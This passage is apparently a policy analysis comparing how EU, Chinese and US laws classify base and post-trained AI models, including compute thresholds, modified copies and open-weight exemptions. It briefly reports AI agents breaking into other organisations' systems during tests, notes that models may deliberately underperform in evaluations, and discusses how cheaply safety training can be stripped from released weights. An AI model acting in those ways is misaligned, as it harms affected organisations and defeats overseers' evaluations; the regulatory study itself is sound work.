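The strongest results for filtering come from biology and medicine, where much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works. They also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without knowing any rare facts. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, and add that filtering has worked for whole scientific fields but not for some narrower topics.

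Programming is a harder case because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers use many of the same skills. A filter broad enough to prevent hacking could therefore make a model much less useful. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. A narrower filter could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but Wallace and colleagues traced gpt-oss's failures at hacking to general weaknesses. Developers are working to fix those weaknesses for commercial reasons, and a filter for hacking material would not prevent that.

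Skills can also come from text that a filter would not flag. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Token filtering could remove such phrases, but only if a classifier flags them as relevant, and Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical knowledge rather than whatever improves medical ability.

There is some evidence that filtering affects more than the recall of facts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also did much worse at answering common health questions in their own words, and their answers were often incoherent. But answering health questions depends heavily on medical facts, and neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues tried to filter out a programming skill. For now, a developer's success in filtering biology is little evidence of how much the same base model could help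 a hacker.

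## What European and Chinese rules count as a model

Lawmakers must decide whether a pretrained checkpoint and its post-trained version are one model or two before they can set release rules for them. The European Union's rules count them as one model if the same developer made both. Chinese regulators have mostly avoided the question because their rules cover services offered to the public rather than model weights.

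### The AI Act's definition

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, but it excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

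"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The test allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition because it does just one kind of task.

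A base model probably counts as competently performing tasks, though a developer might argue otherwise because such a model may answer a question with more questions. The Commission gives an example of a model within the definition, trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP, and doesn't mention instruction tuning. Base models also handle many tasks well once the prompt contains a few examples.

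The research exclusion covers a pretrained checkpoint only while the developer keeps it in-house. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example. A company that posts a base model "for researchers" has therefore probably placed it on the market. The rule is less clear for a university that publishes a model without commercial activity.

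### One model from pretraining onwards

Developers distil, compress and merge models, which makes it hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. The European Commission therefore reads the word "model" broadly. Under this reading, a model's life starts with the large pretraining run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick concludes in *EU Commission* (2025) that a provider's own later work, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, never creates a new model.

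So a provider has one set of duties for the whole family. It keeps one set of technical documentation up to date, applies its copyright policy throughout, and publishes a summary of the training content. If the model is among the most advanced, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health or security, for example. It must check more thoroughly before key decisions.

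How this works in practice depends on what the provider publishes and when.

- **Base and instruct versions together.** The provider places one model on the market, and its documentation has to cover both versions.
- **The base version first, the instruct version months later.** The duties begin with the base version. The later release is an update, for which the provider revises the documentation and, for the most advanced models, the risk assessment.
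- **Only the instruct version.** The base version has no duties of its own, but the provider still has to account for the pretraining in its documentation and its summary of training content.
- **Only the base version.** The provider has the full duties for a general-purpose model. It cannot postpone them by calling the release unfinished.

The second case may, oddly, extend the deadline for new models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Moonshot published Kimi-K2-Base in July 2025. If that release placed the model on the EU market, any assistant Moonshot builds from the same base would seem to get the 2027 deadline too, even if it comes out in 2026 and is far more capable.

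The rule is also unclear about where one pretraining run ends and another begins. The Apertus team made version 1.5 by pretraining version 1.0 on trillions more tokens. The two versions are one model if that training was later development of version 1.0, but two if it was a new large pretraining run. The guidelines describe a large pretraining run as foundational training on a large amount of data, which could fit either reading.

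### When post-training changes the model's legal class

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This total includes post-training, which can therefore raise a model above the threshold.

Suppose a developer spends 9×10^24 FLOP on pretraining and publishes the base version. It then spends 1.5×10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.05×10^25 FLOP and puts the model in the stricter class. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pretraining starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. A developer that had planned the reinforcement learning from the start should therefore have given notice before it published the base version. The guidelines do not specify what a developer that decided on the reinforcement learning later should do about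 the base weights it has already published.

How computing power is counted matters because reinforcement learning uses so much of it to generate attempts. Providers must count all the computing power that contributes to the model's capabilities toward this threshold. If a provider generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it counts the computing power used for all 100. By the same logic, failed attempts in reinforcement learning should count too. A provider can leave out testing, abandoned experiments, and the training of a stronger model whose outputs the new model learns from. Because of this last exclusion, distillation can add a lot of capability while adding little to the count.

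Safety training does not remove a model from the stricter class. A provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the Commission will not accept that safeguards keep a capable model from posing systemic risk. Those safeguards can still help the provider meet its duty to reduce the risk. This is close to premise 3, since a model's class depends on what it can do, even if it has been trained to refuse.

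Filtering one subject out of the pretraining data would probably not change a model's class under this scheme. Filtering does reduce what a model can do, and the Commission invites providers to describe how they selected their data. But a model that knows little about dangerous biology can still match the most advanced models in everything else.

### When someone else changes the model

Different rules apply once another person or company modifies a released model. The Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

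C(modification) > C(original) / 3.

A modifier often won't know the original figure. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the threshold for the original model's class.

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|
| Known to have used 3×10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Systemic risk, training compute unknown | About 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model, training compute unknown | About 3.3×10^22 FLOP |

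Removing safety training always takes far less compute than these figures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 400 billion weights trained on 12.5 trillion tokens would use 3×10^25 FLOP, as in the first row. Fine-tuning it on a million tokens, far more than removal needs, would take 2.4×10^18 FLOP. That is about one four-millionth of the threshold, and abliteration uses even less. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train the model on more than 4 trillion tokens.

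Other consequential changes also fall far short. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, they used about 0.05% as many tokens as in pretraining. Yandex's final reasoning stage, which greatly improved its model's mathematics scores, took about 1.5% of the tokens. If another company had run that stage, it would almost certainly not have become the provider of a new model.

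Modifiers who meet the threshold usually have to document only their own changes and the data they used for them. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the modifier takes on all the duties of that class. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says the high threshold is meant to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

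The guidelines also explain why the threshold is so high. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller modifications. Removing refusals is cheap, common and easy to predict, so it belongs in the original provider's risk assessment, at least for models in the systemic-risk class. For models below that class, the Act's model rules don't require anyone to assess the effects of removing refusals.

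A developer can also clearly exclude the EU from the permitted distribution and use of its model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. For a base model, this could leave a small application company responsible for documenting a pretraining run it knows little about.

### Whether to judge modified models by compute or behaviour

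One objection to the one-third test is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes risk. Teaching a model Finnish could use a third of the original compute without making the model more dangerous, while removing its refusals could take minutes.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a study of one alternative. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose to measure how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. The views are the researchers' own, not the Commission's. Their preferred method scores both models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

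d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|,

where o stands for the original model's scores and m for the modified model's. If d exceeds a set limit, the modified model counts as new. An advantage of adding the differences is that someone who improves a model in several small steps ends up with the same total as someone who does it all at once.

If an original model scores 6, 5, 7 and 4, and a company's further training raises the scores to 7, 6, 9 and 4, then d is 4. If someone abliterates the original and its abilities stay the same, d is 0. The method would therefore detect Yandex's reasoning stage, which the compute test misses, but not the removal of safety training.

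Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of those tendencies but leave it to future work.

Their second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It measures how often the models agree, beyond what one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

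If two models agree 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 60%, κ is (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.75. A regulator could calculate κ for a narrow subject and might detect a change that doesn't show up in the broad scores. But κ works best with multiple-choice questions, which models rarely refuse, so a model stripped of its refusals would give nearly the same answers as the original. To detect missing refusals, a regulator would need to test requests that the original refuses.

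The study sets no limit for either method because the researchers regard that as a policy decision. They also think that whether a modified model counts as new shouldn't depend on how the modification came about. Under the Commission's approach, however, a model given the same training remains the same model if the original provider does the training, but may count as a new one if an outsider does.

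Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest keeping a compute threshold but adding a check for new or increased risks. This would cover abliteration. Thousands of people who post altered models would also count as providers, though many are anonymous and unlikely to file any documents. The check might also cover companies that accidentally weaken a model's safety training, which they could discover only by testing for it. It would be most useful against businesses that regulators can find and penalize.

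The Commission's wording may already allow some of this. The one-third compute figure is only indicative, and the underlying standard includes a significant change in systemic risk. A regulator could therefore argue that stripping the safeguards from a leading model meets that standard, however little compute it takes. However, in its published answers, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one-third, so such a case would surprise providers.

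### What the Code of Practice requires developers to test

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but gives little detail about how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers who don't follow the code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

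The Code's chapter on safety and security does not set separate tests for pretrained and post-trained checkpoints. It instead requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which may include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computation per answer, and which should at least match what a realistic attacker could achieve. Evaluators must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms in tests.

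Under the chapter, once a model is released, independent evaluators should get access to both the most capable version on the market for the risk in question and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The base model is not a substitute for the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that publishes only a base model might have to do some post-training just for the tests, to match what a capable attacker could do.

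The Code applies the same reasoning to safeguards, which should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning to a degree that suits the way the developer releases the model. This standard is demanding for published weights. None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood all their attacks without damaging the model, so a developer could hardly rely on safety training alone. It would have to show that the model is safe enough to release even without its refusals, or that other measures, such as data filtering, reduce the risk.

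Treating a family as one model complicates the duty to protect against theft. Under the Code, developers must protect a model from theft until its weights are publicly available for download. Suppose a developer publishes a base version and keeps a much more capable assistant on its servers. If the two are one model, a literal reader could conclude that the duty ended for both when the base weights went online. That can't be the purpose, because a thief could still gain a great deal by stealing the assistant. The sensible reading is that the duty ends only for the published weights.

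### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts some openly released models from some of its requirements. Their providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because people can learn little about the training data from published weights.

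To qualify, the provider has to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission lists licence terms that would disqualify a model, including restrictions to research use, extra conditions above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for specific uses. Amazon's Ergo would probably not qualify, because larger companies need a separate agreement to offer it as a hosted service.

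Apertus has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but users must give an email address to download it. The Commission treats a demand for personal data much like a demand for payment, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the security of the model. The Apertus team collects the addresses partly to announce updates, some of which remove personal data. It could argue that this purpose is protective, but it is uncertain whether that counts as security.

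A company that publishes its base version and sells access to the assistant can probably keep the exemption. The Commission accepts paid "premium versions of the model with advanced features" alongside a free one, as long as people can still use the free one without restriction. The exemption thus gives companies a mild incentive to open at least one checkpoint, whether pretrained or post-trained.

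None of this applies to models with systemic risk, whose providers have the full set of duties however open the licence is. In effect, the Act applies a lighter regime to ordinary open models than to the most advanced ones. Which regime applies depends on a model's capability, usually estimated from training compute, and not on whether the model has had safety training.

A newer rule does take account of safeguards. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers systems made for this purpose and those placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such content. Paul Weiss, another law firm, says it reaches beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and extends to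 images, video and audio.

The ban applies to systems, whereas the rest of this regime applies to models. If regulators applied it to bare weights, a base model for generating images could breach it by having no safeguards, while a post-trained version of the same model might comply. Filtering such material out of the training data might count as a reasonable measure for the base version. The ban is the clearest opening in EU law for treating the two checkpoints differently, but it covers only one kind of harm and mainly affects image and video models.

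### Enforcement in late 2026

The model rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

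The pressure grew after AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. In November the Commission asked both companies for further details, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

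These cases concern the conduct of agents, which some lawyers doubt the Act covers. The cases do not test whether a base version and an assistant are one model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. A developer who disagreed with the Commission's broad reading could still challenge it there.

Recall is also a weak remedy for open weights. The Commission could make a provider take down its repository and stop companies from selling products based on the model, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Checks before release therefore matter most for these models. The AI Office may struggle to keep up with those checks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended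 at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer content-generating services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The Measures have no compute threshold and do not distinguish pretrained from post-trained models.

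In these rules, a provider is a person or organisation that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface. Providers are responsible for the content their service produces and must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

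The Measures do not mention publishing weights. On the most natural reading, a company that only posts a base model for download is not offering a service, so the duties begin when someone uses the model to run a chatbot for the Chinese public. The wording leaves some doubt, because the definition of a provider includes programming interfaces as one way of offering a service without excluding others. Large developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba gain little from the distinction, because they also run public services that have to meet the requirements.

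Under the technical requirements that accompanied the Measures in 2024, a service had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should. Few base models would pass without further work such as safety training, and the company offering the service had to do that work, not the company that published the weights. The same document required companies to build public services only on foundation models already registered with the authorities. This gave the publisher of a base model a practical reason to register it, even without a direct duty to do so. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025, so these figures describe the first version of the regime.

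The Chinese approach resembles Howard's proposal to regulate systems rather than models, although China's rules are mainly concerned with what the public sees and reads. The approach suits harms that occur through a popular service, which officials can inspect and shut down. It does much less about someone who downloads a base model and runs it privately, because that person offers no service. The EU's rules give the publisher of the same base model duties from the day of release.

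## How American laws and bills define a model and its modified versions

American lawmakers mostly decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. If a developer crosses a law's compute threshold only during post-training, the law may cover the assistant but not the base model it came from. The European rules avoid this problem by treating everything one provider makes from a pretraining run as a single model. No U.S. federal statute covers either the base model or the assistant yet, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, and members of Congress have proposed several bills.

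### Two earlier definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about "dual-use foundation models". These were large general models that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against those uses.

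The order therefore adopted something close to premise 3. Its definition depended on what a model could do after an easy modification, so trained refusals made no difference. A base model would also have qualified if a short prompt or a little fine-tuning made it dangerous. But the order never defined "easily", so, like premise 2, it leaves open how much extra work is too much.

In practice, the reporting duty depended on a simpler test, the amount of computation used in training. The law firm Fenwick notes in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was meant to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

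California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, dealt with modified versions in more detail. It defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It sorted whatever people made from a covered model into two groups.

- If someone fine-tuned it with 3×10^25 operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, the result was a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer.
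- Copies with less fine-tuning were "covered model derivatives", as were unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that these did not cause or enable catastrophic harm.

Under SB 1047's definitions, an abliterated copy would have been a derivative, so the original developer would have had to plan for it. The European Commission's guidelines imply much the same without stating it.

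The final version required only reasonable care, which partly addresses Howard's objection that no developer can guarantee its model will be harmless. But tamper-resistant safeguards have performed poorly in tests, so the developer of a very dangerous open model might have had no reasonable precaution except keeping the weights private.

The bill also had a gap, because fine-tuning could create a new covered model only if the starting model was already covered. Suppose a developer spent 8×10^25 operations on pretraining and 4×10^25 on post-training. The base model would have been below the threshold, so the fine-tuning rule would not have applied to the post-trained model. The developer could have argued that neither model was covered, since the bill did not clearly require adding the two stages together.

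Under California's SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but wanted a law based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) blames the end of both SB 1047 and the executive order on fears that such rules would slow innovation.

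### California's SB 53

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires developers to publish information and report serious incidents, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

The legal publisher Counsel Stack reproduces the law's definitions. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A base model fits this description at least as well as an assistant does. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the law specifies what to count:

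C(total) = C(original training run) + C(later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications).

The second term covers work the developer does on a "preceding foundation model". This closes the gap in SB 1047, because a developer can no longer stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The definition leaves out some details that the European guidelines cover, such as whether to count the computing power used to generate training data, so a developer close to the threshold could get different totals depending on how it counts.

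To "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing a model's weights clearly counts as deployment, whether or not the model has had safety training. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can send a base checkpoint to a testing laboratory without deploying it. A public upload "for researchers" probably isn't exempt, since anyone can download the weights for any purpose.

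Services such as Amazon's Nova Forge are harder to classify. If an early checkpoint offered there were above the threshold, Amazon could argue that its customers were helping to develop the model. The exception seems meant for contractors and testers, but its wording is broad enough to support that argument.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "new" or "substantially modified", although both terms matter when a developer publishes two checkpoints of the same model.

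Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Since deploying a model includes offering it for modification, a developer that publishes weights should arguably consider what people could do after removing the model's refusals.

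The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". So a developer that has published an assistant can't dismiss the base model's risks by arguing that the assistant already provides the same information. This is stricter than a marginal-risk test, which would take existing models into account.

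The legislature kept control of these definitions. An earlier draft let the state's attorney general change which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. If the threshold misses important base models, the legislature will have to pass an amendment.

### New York, Illinois and the size of the threshold

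New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) notes that all three use revenue only to identify large frontier developers, so a small company that trains a large enough model is still a frontier developer.

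New York's legislature first passed a broader definition in June 2025, which would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a clause would stop developers from using distillation to stay below a compute threshold. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes the state measures as an inspiration for a possible federal law. A vague term in California's law can therefore spread to other laws. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

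The threshold is high enough to exclude many open models. Meta reported using about 3.8×10^25 operations to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024. That is well above the European threshold for systemic risk but less than half of California's threshold of 10^26. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size would need to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. For most of the open models in the studies above, these laws require no report on either the base or the instruct version.

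### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 and led it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, which Trahan's office summarises in *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. FPF notes that the draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The July bill dropped this condition for its basic duties but kept it for higher tiers of developer.

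The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model in almost the same way as California does. Both use a threshold of 10^26 operations and count the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California also counts "other material modifications", while the federal bill counts any "other substantial modification", a term it defines separately.

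A substantial modification is "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's three examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing a model weight, and adding a new feature. These mostly change what other people can do with a model, and they may involve no training.

The definition therefore fits poorly into the count of training compute. Suppose a developer continues pretraining on several trillion more tokens, as the Apertus team did for version 1.5. The extra training may be neither part of the original run nor fine-tuning in the usual sense. California would probably count it as a material modification. Under the federal wording, the developer could argue that the extra training did not change how the model was deployed and need not be counted. The drafters probably did not intend this, since the sponsors'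 *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the count as covering all substantial modifications after the original run.

The definition works much better as a trigger for reports. Under the federal bill, a frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is new or includes a substantial modification. Suppose a company has offered an assistant through its website for a year and then publishes the weights. The model hasn't changed, so under California's law the company could deny deploying a "substantially modified version". The federal bill lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so the company would have to publish a new report if the release called for a risk assessment. Releasing a capable model's weights almost certainly would, because people could then remove the safety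 training.

The bill is less clear about ordinary retraining. If a company uses reinforcement learning to make its hosted assistant much more capable but offers it in the same way, the company has changed the model more than its deployment. The result might count as a new model or as a model with a new feature. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for which modifications are substantial.

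"Deploy" has nearly the same meaning as in California, including the exception for development and evaluation. The July bill also requires large frontier developers to secure their "nonpublic model weights". If a developer publishes a base model but keeps the assistant built from it private, this requirement therefore still covers the assistant's weights. The European Code of Practice is less clear on this point.

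Large developers must also assess whether each frontier model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". They consider their safeguards separately, when deciding whether to deploy the model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

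### Existing models and stripped copies under the July bill

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a weapon, while the July federal bill's definition covers help "that is not publicly available". A developer publishing a base model could argue that the model's help is already publicly available because the developer's online assistant provides the same help. But the bill also copies California's exclusion for public information, which doesn't count information as public if it is available only from other foundation models. A regulator would have to decide whether "help" and "information" call for different comparisons.

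The July bill could also have an odd effect on open releases, because it counts any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. In California, unauthorised modification counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model under a licence that forbids users to remove the model's safeguards. Read literally, the federal bill might treat each copy with its safeguards removed as an incident that the company must report once it learns of the copy. A company using the Apache 2.0 licence would have no such duty, because that licence permits modification. The drafters were probably thinking of someone breaking into a company's servers, but the definition isn't limited to private weights.

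### A worked example

A developer might use 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and 4×10^25 for post-training. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.2×10^26, so the assistant is a frontier model under both SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The table shows whether different releases would require a transparency report. The answers are an interpretation of the wording, which a court or regulator could read differently.

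| What the developer does | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the assistant to the public for the first time | Report | Report |
| Later publishes the weights of the hosted assistant | Unclear | Report, if the release calls for a risk assessment |
| Publishes the base model before starting post-training | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Publishes the base model after the assistant | Probably no report | Probably no report, with a possible exception |

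The base model probably falls outside both texts because its own training used only 8×10^25 operations. Both texts add the operations used in later training to the total for a "preceding foundation model", which suggests that the earlier and resulting models are separate. Someone who downloads the base model also gets no benefit from the later 4×10^25 operations.

A regulator could defend the opposite reading, because both definitions include "any subsequent" fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Once the developer has carried out these later stages, the regulator could assign the full total to the base model as well. This would bring the American rules close to the European approach, but a base model could then become a frontier model months after its release, without any change to the published file. The definitions would need clearer wording to support such an unusual result.

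The developer's plans also affect its legal status, but they do not trigger the duty to publish a report. In California, a person who starts training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold is already a frontier developer. A developer that planned from the start to cross the threshold through post-training therefore has that status when it publishes the base model. But the reporting duty applies to deploying a frontier model, which the law defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the base model has not yet reached that threshold.

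Someone might argue that publishing the base model after the assistant substantially modifies the existing frontier model, though it would be strange to call an earlier checkpoint a modified version of a later one. The July bill offers a slightly better argument, because releasing "a model weight of" a frontier model can count as a substantial modification. But the bill defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model that the developer adjusted through training. If post-training changed nearly all the numbers, the base model's weights are mostly not in the assistant.

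The answer could change if the developer post-trained the model with the method Lermen and colleagues used on Llama, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The assistant would then still contain the base model's weights, and publishing them would release weights of a frontier model. Developers are unlikely to do 4×10^25 operations of post-training this way, but the example shows that a duty could depend on an engineering choice with little connection to risk.

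Now suppose pretraining used 1.1×10^26 operations. The base model would be a frontier model by itself, and publishing it first would clearly require a report. If the developer published the assistant first and the base model a month later, whether the base model needed its own report would depend on the meaning of "new". The base model is older than the assistant, but the public has not had access to it before. The sensible reading is that "new" means newly deployed, since a report about an assistant may contain little information about a version with no trained refusals. Neither text defines the word, so the developer could argue that its first report already covered both.

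The threshold can therefore produce opposite results for two similar base models. A developer that trains a base model with 1.1×10^26 operations must publish a report even if it never post-trains the model. If the developer uses 8×10^25 operations instead, it probably needs no report for the base model, even if it has an assistant above the threshold. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but could not lower it to correct this.

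### When someone else does the post-training

Suppose instead that company A pretrains a base model with 8×10^25 operations and publishes it, and company B downloads it and adds 4×10^25 operations of post-training. B's assistant is a frontier model, because the total includes A's training run. It is less clear whether anyone has to publish a report on it.

Company A never trained or deployed a model above the threshold. Under California's law, B is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and B itself used only a third of the total. If only B's own use counts, the frontier model has no frontier developer. The law could also be read to count the computing power B inherited from A, because its technical test includes the original run. The July bill has a similar ambiguity, though its wording fits this second reading slightly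 better.

The second reading makes more sense. Otherwise, two companies could split the training and avoid a duty that either would have had if it had trained the same model alone. B would also be the provider of a new model under the European guidelines, since its 4×10^25 operations exceed a third of A's 8×10^25. Few outsiders will be in this position, though, because B's share would cost about $40 million at the price implied by SB 1047's figures ($100 million for 10^26 operations).

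Cheap modifications raise a different problem. If someone strips the refusals from a published frontier model and uploads the result, more than 10^26 operations still went into training the altered copy. Under the first reading, the uploader is not a frontier developer because the modification took almost no computing power. Under the second, all the computing power used to train the original counts toward the uploader's total, so a hobbyist who spent a few dollars could owe the same report as a major company. The laws would work better if they set a minimum for the modifier's own contribution, as SB 1047 did and the European guidelines do.

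Neither SB 53 nor the July bill requires the original developer to publish a new report when someone else uploads an altered copy, because the original developer isn't the one deploying it. The developer's best chance to deal with the risk is therefore the assessment it makes before publishing the weights. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring reasonable care to prevent serious harm from derivatives, while the newer laws rely mainly on disclosure.

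### The proposals of late 2026

By December 2026, the debate in Congress had moved well beyond disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. None of the three bills is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

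| Proposal | Status | Conditions before release | Who evaluates the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
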